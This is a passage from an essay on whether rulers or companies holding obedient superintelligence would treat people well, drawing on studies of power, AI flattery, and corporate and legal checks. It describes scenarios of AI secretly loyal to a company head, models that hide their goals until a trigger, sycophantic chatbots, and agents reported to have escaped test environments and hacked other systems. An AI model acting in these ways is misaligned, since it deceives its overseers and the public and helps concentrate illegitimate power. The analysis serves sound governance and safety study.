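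*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) repeated Piff's negotiation task as part of a project with 33,536 participants, compared with 108 in the original study. People of higher social class were slightly less willing to deceive in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. The task was hypothetical in both studies.

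However, Batruch and her co-authors also found that narcissism and entitlement rose with class in every country except Switzerland. Participants ranked their own social class, and narcissists may rank themselves too high, which could explain some of the link. If the link is real, higher-class people tend to think more highly of themselves without treating others worse. But even rich people have to obey laws and protect their reputations, so it is unclear whether someone who didn't have to would still treat others no worse.

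### Rulers who stay in office for a long time

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson gave a well-known reason to expect secure rulers to govern better. He compared rulers to bandits: a roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while a stationary bandit leaves people enough to keep working so that he can rob them again. Suppose a region produces $100 million a year but would produce nothing more after a bandit took everything. A bandit who expects to stay three years does better to take 40% each year, for a total of $120 million, than to take everything at once. He may even build roads, because they increase what he can take.

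Olson, like Herd, argues that security improves behaviour, but his reason depends on rulers benefiting from human labour. Olson's "stationary bandit" takes less from his subjects because their work makes him richer. If AI did that work, expecting a longer reign would give him no extra reason for restraint.

*The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2015) found that economic growth and the quality of institutions tended to get worse the longer rulers stayed in office. If security improved rulers as Olson or Herd describes, we might have expected the reverse. But time in office is a poor measure of security. Some rulers last for decades because they keep jailing their rivals, and rulers have fewer years left to plan for as they age. A controller whom AI kept young and safe might avoid both problems.

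Studies of personalist regimes, in which one person holds the power that a party or army would otherwise share, have similar findings. Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that such rulers were more likely to start international conflicts than dictators who answered to a party elite. In 2020 Erica Frantz and colleagues found that repression increased as dictators took more power for themselves. These findings count against the view that greater power improves people. Herd can reply that these rulers were powerful but not safe, since personalist dictators who lose power are especially likely to end up exiled, imprisoned or dead.

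Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Robespierre asked the French assembly to abolish the death penalty in 1791, and by 1794 he helped lead a government that had guillotined thousands of people. But he governed during a war and a revolt, and his enemies executed him that July, so fear could explain the change as well as power could.

Mao is a harder case for Herd. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him privately about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that was causing a famine. Mao dismissed Peng and began purging other critics. The famine went on to kill tens of millions of people. Mao had ruled for ten years and had few serious rivals, yet he seems to have treated a largely accurate warning as an attack. Some people may feel threatened however safe they are, and a superintelligence that removed every real danger might not reassure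 them.

### Would an AI adviser correct a ruler?

Peng could not make Mao listen, but a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than a defence minister, and the ruler could not suspect it of wanting his job. There is some evidence that AI can change stubborn minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But these people had agreed to the conversation, and changing their minds about facts didn't require them to admit that they had ruined other people's lives.

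An obedient AI might also flatter the ruler. Herd expects it to do so only on request, and adds that the ruler would remember asking, which would make it harder to deceive himself. But current systems have learned to flatter without being asked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it praised users excessively, and said that it had relied too heavily on users' short-term approval in training. Herd accepts that current AI flatters people but argues that a superintelligence would need to tell truth from fantasy to plan well. That is plausible, but a system can know the truth and still leave out what its user doesn't like to hear.

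Flattery could make a ruler less willing to put right any harm he had done. In a 2025 study, published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven AI models with human advisers. The models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, some participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again.

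A flattered ruler might not notice the flattery, either. In 2025 Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about politics. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, and more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them highly biased. A ruler with the same reaction could replace an honest adviser with a flatterer and believe that he was correcting the adviser's bias. He would not have to ask for flattery, as Herd supposes he would.

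Both studies measured opinions and intentions after short conversations, so they don't show what happens after years with the same adviser. Chatbots that disagreed with people made them less extreme and less certain, which suggests that the adviser's manner matters a great deal. But the ruler decides which kind of adviser to keep. Herd concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers and defend their bad decisions, and that some would tell their AI to flatter them.

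### Where reflection leads

Even a ruler with an honest adviser might reflect for centuries without becoming good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with superintelligent help would come to understand what is good and want to pursue it, though many readers of their early drafts believed they would. If those readers are right, even a global dictator might bring about an excellent future.

One reason is that few people want to do whatever turns out to be best. Most want to do particular things, such as help the poor or support a friend, and would still want to if an argument showed that something else mattered more. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that after long ethical reflection you would conclude that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, but you would probably buy the present anyway. A ruler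 could likewise hear what his wiser self would do and decide that he didn't want to become that person.

Rulers might also limit what they reflect on. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether those goals are wrong. A religious ruler could ask a superintelligence to work out what his faith requires without asking whether the faith is true.

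People who did reflect freely might still reach different conclusions. Herd expects most of them to arrive at something like "libertarian utilitarianism", where they want people to be happy and free but keep plenty of resources for their own projects. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two rulers could both decide to create as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

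They reach a similar conclusion whether or not there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, those truths may seem alien to us, and a ruler could learn them without caring, or avoid learning them because they might change what he wanted. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up agreeing.

However, Moorhouse and MacAskill set a much higher standard than Herd does. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve something near the best possible future. Herd's forecast requires only that a ruler want people to be healthy, safe and reasonably free, and people with very different philosophies already agree on those goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments are therefore stronger against Herd's hope that many rulers would end up close to the ideal than against the prediction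 that most would treat people well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's account of past moral progress is more troubling for Herd, because much of that progress came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after a long campaign by the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so their beliefs followed the change in their conduct. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about beings that can't apply such pressure, such as chickens in factory farms or digital minds designed never to complain. Humans under a ruler with secure and absolute power would be nearly as unable to apply it.

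## Whether institutions can bind the controllers

A controller's character matters less if somebody else can stop him from doing harm. Constitutions, courts, elections and company boards exist partly for this purpose. Their designers need only decide which mistakes they most want to avoid, and can do so without settling what rulers are like.

### Rules for knaves

In a 1741 essay on the independence of Parliament, the Scottish philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Hume didn't think this was true of most people, and found it strange that "a maxim should be true in politics which is false in fact." He attributed this to people behaving worse in groups. Someone acting alone fears disgrace, but a member of a party can count on his side to applaud whatever helps it. If Hume was right, the private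 decency of a company's directors or a president's advisers is a poor guide to what they would do together.

James Madison reasoned similarly in Federalist 51, his 1788 essay defending the draft US Constitution. He considered elections the main control on a government but thought a country needed further precautions. His solution was to divide power among officials and give each the means and a personal motive to resist the others. Senators protecting their own power, for example, would resist a president who sought more. The scheme needs rivals of comparable strength, so it would do little against a president whose AI could outwit every other branch of government.

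In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that designers of institutions should assume rulers are selfish, even if most are not, because a bad ruler can do more harm than a good one does good. Suppose that, without constraints, a good ruler produces benefits worth 100 and a bad ruler does harm worth 1,000. A strict rule would prevent all of the harm but reduce the benefits to 90.

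| Chance that the ruler is a knave | Average result without the rule | Average result with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| 9% | 1.0 | 81.9 |

The rule is worth having if the chance of a knave is at least about 1%. A strict rule could therefore be sensible even if Herd is right that most controllers would do good.

These figures assume that a knave can't get rid of the rule. If good rulers obey it and knaves abolish it, the rule hinders good rulers without stopping knaves. With a 9% chance of a knave, the rule is still worth having unless knaves could remove it about nine times out of ten. With a 2% chance, it is worth having only if it survives at least about half of their attempts. So it matters a great deal who could remove each of the constraints that now apply to AI companies and governments.

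### When rules make people worse

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution for knaves can produce knaves. When laws make people feel distrusted, they may stop regarding good conduct as their own responsibility. The American economist Samuel Bowles collected evidence for this in *The Moral Economy* (2016). When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, about twice as many came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. After Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year, about ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before.

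A 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld is closer to the case of a ruler. One player decided how much money to give another, who could first set a minimum. On average, players gave less when the other had set one.

This objection is weaker against binding a ruler than against fining parents. A fine works by changing what people want to do, so it can fail if they resent it, but a veto works even on someone who resents it. In the example with a 9% chance of a knave, the rule would be a mistake only if resentment ruined nearly everything a good ruler did. With a 1% chance, even slight resentment would make it a mistake.

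Frey's point may matter more for the people around the ruler. Constitutions depend on officials and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders out of a sense of duty, and an employer who treats them all as suspects might weaken that sense of duty. Bowles does not think incentives always have this effect. Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, after a campaign presenting it as a way to protect the countryside. Within weeks, shoppers cut their use of the bags by more than 90%.

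### Why rulers have had to obey rules

A constitution restrains a ruler only if other people act on it. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed the next day.

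Soldiers sometimes go along with a coup even when most of them dislike the plotters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers dread fighting one another, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. A small faction can win if everyone else believes it has already won. By the same logic, a constitution can survive because soldiers expect one another to defend it. Davidson thinks this expectation is very strong in the United States, and that a president would find it extremely hard to get soldiers to help overturn the Constitution.

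Even a successful coup leaves the new rulers dependent on other people. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that the army eventually returned power to civilians. The soldiers belonged to the society they ruled and couldn't run the country without its cooperation.

### How AI could make refusal useless

In Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this check. One is for leaders to replace soldiers and officials with AI that is personally loyal to them. This need not begin as a plot. In one scenario, a government buys military robots in a hurry during a crisis. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would obey an illegal order from the head of state.

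AI could also be secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it, as in the coup scenario Hadshar sketched for 80,000 Hours. This would be easier to arrange if AI had already replaced the employees who might notice. Researchers have built experimental models that hide their goals until a particular moment, so the idea is not purely speculative.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They would then have far better strategic advice and technology than the courts, legislators and rivals meant to restrain them, even if no AI had yet replaced a soldier or an official.

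In all three cases, the leader could later discard the human allies who helped at the start. A plotter might also succeed if most military AI merely stayed out of a constitutional crisis. Davidson told AXRP that if 90% of the systems did nothing, the 10% loyal to the plotter might face no opposition.

Davidson told the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligence, and that their heads will use it to gain somewhat more influence. As an early sign, he cited Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions, which made it promote political views Musk likes. Davidson is less sure that executives would go as far as making an AI secretly loyal to them, or that this would work. Armed forces use hundreds of different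 systems and check them for foreign interference, so one company's AI might never gain control of enough of them.

Davidson suggested there might be two doubtful steps, each with a chance of about 40%, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether to add the risk from heads of state to the risk from companies. If each were 10% and they were independent, the combined risk would be 19%. His reasoning therefore fits a figure of 15–20% at least as well as 10%, though all the inputs are guesses. He considers the risk greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already face few checks.

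A coup in the leading country would also affect foreigners. Davidson expects a democratic United States to treat other countries tolerably well, partly because its AI companies would compete for foreign customers and so keep prices down. A dictator could order all of those companies to charge as much as possible.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and guard their systems against their own executives. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Those that depend on more than one party, such as government oversight of a company, would be harder to remove. Leaders may also be more willing to accept limits now, while none of them knows who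 will end up ahead.

### Famine and the right to vote

cousin_it's main historical evidence for spreading power is that India's famines "instantly stopped" at independence. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known version of this argument. As Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, put it, no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines are easy to prevent, because a government can hire the poor on public works so that they can afford food, and a government that faces elections and critical newspapers has a strong reason to do so. India's last famine under British rule came in 1943, four years before independence. China's economy was in many ways doing better than India's, but nearly 30 million Chinese people died in the famine of 1958–61, while the government kept the policies responsible for three years.

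Independence explains less of India's improvement than cousin_it suggests. Tirthankar Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, shows that famine deaths fell sharply from about 1915, more than thirty years before the British left. The three great famines of the late nineteenth century had cancelled out almost all of the population's natural growth over 25 years, but in 1907–08 the colonial government dealt effectively with a widespread crop failure. Roy argues that railways had made it cheaper to move grain, and that officials had learned to predict shortages and organise relief. That famines became rare under colonial rule suggests it was not their only cause.

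But the Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million people after these improvements. A crop had failed and the government was buying up food for the war. Sen blames official apathy for much of the disaster. Roy and Sen may each explain a different part of the record. Railways and better information made it possible to prevent famines, and elections gave rulers a reason to do so every time.

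Elections haven't always prevented famine, either. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) argues in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* that the Indian state of Bihar had a famine in 1966–67. The government declared one in April 1967. One survey found that people in several areas were eating about 1,200 calories a day, down from 2,200 the year before. Official figures put the death rate at 13.9 per thousand, compared with a normal rate of about 10, which would mean roughly 200,000 extra deaths in a state of around 50 million people. This weakens Sen's claim that democracies never have famines, but the death toll was far smaller than in Bengal or China.

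Sudan is a more serious counterexample. It had competitive elections and a free press from 1986 to 1989, when an exceptionally severe famine struck the south. Southerners had too few seats in the national assembly, and the newspapers largely ignored them. Elections seem to protect people whose votes the government needs and whose suffering makes the news.

A free press tells rulers that people are starving and puts pressure on them to act. A superintelligence could supply the information, but an obedient one would not supply the pressure. Mao received an accurate warning from his defence minister and punished him for it. India's record suggests that accountability is better at preventing disasters than at securing a decent life. According to Myhrvold-Hanssen, 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished after half a century of democracy.

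### OpenAI's board

Few AI companies have put formal limits on their own leaders, and OpenAI's have been tested hardest. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. When it later created a business to raise money, the charity's board kept control, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had left the board.

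OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. Many of them trusted Altman, and they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees who can refuse to work may therefore protect a leader instead of restraining one. If AI had been doing their jobs, their threat to quit would have been empty, and whoever could give the AI orders would probably have won.

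OpenAI's founders foresaw the danger of one person gaining control. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case made many of the founders' early emails public. In 2017 they were discussing a new for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control at first, though he said this would soon change. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk for himself and Greg Brockman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning AI as capable as people. He added that OpenAI existed partly to prevent such a dictatorship. In the same email he told Sam Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They had all presumably joined to do good, but within two years they were treating one another as possible knaves, much as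 Hume would have advised.

OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get the rest. The cap would matter only if AI became extremely profitable. If a $1 billion investment had grown to $1 trillion, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the charity would have received $900 billion.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control. Musk asked a federal judge to halt the change, and she refused in March 2025. But after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI announced in May that the charity would stay in control. Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the charity can appoint and remove the company's directors and owns about 26% of its shares, with a right to more if their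 value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the limit on investors' profits is gone, so the investor in the example could keep nearly the whole $1 trillion.

OpenAI's leaders and investors removed a promise to share extreme wealth before it had cost them anything. Two elected state officials preserved the charity's formal control of the company, and OpenAI would probably need their agreement to end it. That control may not be very independent, because nearly the same people sat on the charity's and the company's boards when the restructuring took effect.

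### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they chose a different design. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) gives the mission as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The mission alone is a weak constraint, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting it.

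The founders therefore added a trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust has substantial formal power.

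Well before Anthropic went public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that other shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. The stock-market listing in November 2026 put the founders in a strong position to decide whether that happens. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of shares, of which the public can buy one. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, explained that the founders jointly hold a single share of another class, which gives them a narrow majority of the votes on general matters, so no combination of outside investors can outvote them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. If so, the trust will restrain the founders' successors more than the founders themselves.

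The trust has not yet faced an open conflict like the one at OpenAI. If it tried to remove a popular chief executive, it would face the same threat of mass resignation, and the founders and employees could also vote to overrule it. It would have the best chance of succeeding if the dispute divided the founders.

Anthropic's suppliers may have more influence than its trustees for now, because it can't train models without their equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares, while Google bought about $10 billion of shares. A supplier could hold Anthropic back by stopping deliveries, which an ordinary shareholder can't do. But suppliers are likely to use this influence to get paid, and the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised makes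 it less dependent on their loans.

### When a company refuses its government

In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that attack without human involvement. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

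cousin_it cites the demand as evidence that rulers want AI that never questions them. It is fair evidence that this government did not want a supplier to set limits. The officials had an argument, however. They answer to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic's executives answer mostly to themselves, and a company that can veto military decisions has a good deal of unaccountable power of its own.

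Anthropic refused and survived. It sued its own government and held a record share sale a little over eight months later, although its relations with the administration were still prominent enough to appear in the headline of an article about the filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). But its refusal did not leave the government without AI, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours. OpenAI said that its contract contained similar limits. One supplier's refusal, like one soldier's, makes a difference only if enough others also refuse.

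Anthropic could drop its exceptions whenever it negotiates a new contract. The government could also avoid them by using another supplier, or try to override them by law. Hegseth had threatened to use a statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress could make the limits harder to remove by enacting them, since they would then apply to every supplier and a president could not remove them in a negotiation.

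### Rules written into the models

If soldiers and officials can no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part, AI might be able to stop it by refusing instead. Anthropic pursues this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude's character and conduct. The constitution observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or voters can still hold the winner to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly. The constitution includes helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society among the few things Claude must never do.

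A model that reliably followed this rule would refuse some orders that its controllers sincerely meant, so it would not be fully obedient. That would remove much of the danger from a bad controller. But someone planning a coup could divide the work into innocent-looking tasks, and the model might not recognise them as parts of a coup.

The people who train the model could also remove the rule. In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the company's legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it, because Claude's own values might be faulty. The constitution also applies only to models for general use, and Anthropic says it trains some specialised models differently. The rule therefore protects the public from Claude's customers much better than from Anthropic's leaders. Employees might expose an attempt to remove it, but only while the company still needed employees for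 the training.

OpenAI and Microsoft put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control. In October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of OpenAI's rules, ahead of values such as avoiding harm and supporting human agency. OpenAI writes the firm boundaries that users can't override, and it can change them. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above finishing a task, as THE Journal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Microsoft plans to revise the draft before using it in training, so nobody has tested it yet.

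Rules of this kind guard against AI that pursues its own aims. They protect less well against the person in charge, and may even help him, because AI that never resists authorised people will not resist one who is planning a coup. Anthropic's rule has the opposite weakness, since a model that judges its controllers' legitimacy can misjudge it and disobey a lawful government. Designers have to decide which failure worries them more, and a forecaster who distrusts powerful people has reason to prefer Anthropic's approach.

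In all three companies, the people the rules would need to restrain can rewrite them, and there may be little to stop them. When Musk changed the chatbot Grok, he could alter what it told millions of people without anyone else's permission. An outside body could make such changes harder by checking that a company had trained its models on the rules it published, but inspectors would need a law that gave them access.

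### Laws and agreements

The European Union has gone furthest towards such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). These powers now face their first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' tests.

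The fines might not deter anyone who expected to control a superintelligence. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, less than a fiftieth of what the company raised in November. Like the parents in Haifa, a company might treat such a fine as a price. Losing the European market would hurt more, but a company that no longer needed customers could give it up.

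The law also exempts military and national-security uses, so it would not apply to a president or general who used AI to take power. European legislators could weaken it, and the Commission could decline to enforce it, perhaps under pressure from the United States. But no American company or president can repeal it alone, so it is more independent of the likely controllers than any company's own rules, though Europe cannot stop what they do at home.

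Companies have some reason to want rules that bind their rivals as well. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind, but a law or treaty could slow everyone at once. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will take broader steps to slow development only if the whole industry does.

On 30 November 2026, in a speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and accidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It does not yet bind any government. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy a promise that humans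 will stay in control, because such a promise does not specify which humans. The independent checks could do more to restrain a controller, if inspectors could find out whom the most powerful systems obeyed.

Any government could decline to sign the compact, and one that signed could probably leave. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other countries responded with sanctions, which hurt North Korea but did not make it disarm. Sanctions would have even less effect on a country whose AI could make everything it used to import. An agreement would therefore have to give inspectors access while each country still needed the others' chips, trade or goodwill, and before any country was far enough ahead to ignore the others' complaints.

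## How well motives predict conduct in a position no one has held

If institutions can't bind a controller, forecasters have little to go on except the controller's motives. The philosopher James Mill faced a similar problem in his *Essay on Government* (1820). He thought the historical evidence on absolute monarchs was mixed. Nero and Caligula had terrorised their subjects, but the Danes had made their king absolute in 1660 and were as well governed as any people in Europe. Mill therefore reasoned from human nature. He argued that people want wealth and power and will use others to get them, and concluded that any ruler without checks would plunder his subjects.

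The historian Thomas Macaulay attacked this reasoning in 1829. If Mill meant only that people do what they most want to do, he was right, but nobody could predict anything from it. We could only infer what a man wanted after seeing what he did. A king who gives away his fortune and a king who hoards it are both doing what they want. Herd's claim that a secure ruler's conduct would depend wholly on preferences is true in the same way, but it doesn't specify what the ruler would prefer. We can make predictions from self-interest in the narrow sense used so far, but some of them are wrong.

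### How far self-interest explains what people do

In 1990 and 1991, David Sears and Carolyn Funk published reviews of the research on whether Americans favour policies that benefit them personally. Personal benefit usually made little difference. Unemployed people were not much keener than others on government job guarantees, and parents whose children might have to take a bus to a racially integrated school were not much more opposed to busing. Party loyalty and ideology predicted opinions better. Self-interest mattered more when the stakes were large and obvious, as when California homeowners voted on a big property tax cut in 1978.

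Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban disagree sharply with this consensus in their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*. They argue that earlier researchers counted too few things as interests. People's sex lives, for example, may give them a stake in access to abortion, much as their incomes give them a stake in taxes. They may be right, but each interest they add makes the theory fit more opinions, which brings it closer to the version Macaulay called useless.

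Narrow self-interest is also a better predictor in some newer work. *Carving Out*, an experiment summarised by PoliSciData, used age limits in proposed policies to separate self-interest from sympathy for people like oneself. It found clear effects of self-interest among older Americans facing possible cuts to Medicare (their public health insurance) and among people too old to qualify for a hypothetical student-debt scheme.

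People tend to think others are more selfish than themselves. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. According to the blog Experimental History, 63% said they would do it for nothing and 73% for $15. But they guessed that only 32% of their peers would do it for nothing and 62% for $15. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with about 1,600 people in the United States and Britain. Participants again overestimated the effect of payment on others, by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. They also overestimated how much people's views on smoking rules depended on whether they smoked.

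These studies compare guesses about other people with people's accounts of themselves, which may be too flattering. Only about 3% of people actually give blood. A study of nearly 100,000 donors in northern Ohio, reported by Medical Xpress (2013), compared blood drives that offered gift cards with drives that did not. Among people who had given before, a $5 card raised the likelihood of giving by 26% and a $10 card by 52%, although some of them had switched from other sites.

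The students in Miller and Ratner's study thought that $15 would raise their own rate of giving by about a sixth and nearly double everyone else's. The increase in Ohio for a $10 card falls between those two predictions. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people both underestimate their own self-interest and overestimate other people's.

People may also exaggerate their selfishness in public. Miller (2001) argues in *The norm of self-interest* that Western cultures teach people that self-interest is, and should be, a powerful motive, so they speak and act as if they were more self-interested than they are. A company founder who calls a donation good for business may be hiding a kinder motive. This makes it harder to infer a future controller's motives from the reasons they give.

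Self-interest predicts conduct best in markets. In experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962, students who knew only their own costs or values traded with one another, and prices soon settled near the level that economic theory predicts. But the students' motives may not have been the main reason. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did. The rules of the market therefore seem to explain much of the result, and a controller with no rivals would not have to follow such rules.

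A controller would have an enormous personal stake in staying in power, so self-interest is probably a good guide to whether they would try to. Once secure, they would have almost no stake in whether a distant city had clean water. Decisions like that are more like political opinions, which self-interest has predicted poorly.

### When one person decides

Averages are little help to people who all depend on one controller, so it matters how much individual rulers differ. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) measured how much rulers affect their countries' economic growth. A bad economy may cause a change of ruler as well as result from one, so they studied 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the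 five years after, and checked whether it had changed more than it usually did in that country.

Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, which after twenty years would make a country about 50% richer than it would otherwise have been. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. The effects were strongest among autocrats with no political parties or legislature to limit them, and Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies.

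On average, growth hardly changed when a leader died, because gains in some countries cancelled out losses in others. Someone who predicted the average every time would have missed the gains and losses that mattered to the people affected. Neither the leader's age nor their time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall.

Later studies have only partly confirmed these results. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test and also found that political leaders matter, particularly outside democracies. Jones and Olken's sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed an effect in democracies. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and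 that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders. A country's average growth under a leader was almost useless for judging that leader's contribution. So leaders probably matter, but it is hard to tell which ones were good, even after they have gone.

Growth is also an imperfect measure here because some of the difference between leaders comes from competence, which would matter less if a superintelligence did the planning. Still, if individual character matters most where other people can do least to limit a ruler, it should probably matter more for a controller without rivals than for anyone Jones and Olken studied. Chief executives who seem to make little difference now might make a large difference if they no longer had to satisfy customers and investors.

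Studying a particular person might improve only a little on predicting from the average, because people are less consistent than we tend to think. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict behaviour from personality and found that the correlation was usually no higher than about 0.3. If that figure applied to generosity, someone who was more generous than average in one situation would have about a 60% chance of being more generous than average in another, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. Averaging over many situations gives much better predictions of how a person usually behaves, but ruling the world would be a single situation, unlike any the candidate had been in before.

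### The American atomic monopoly

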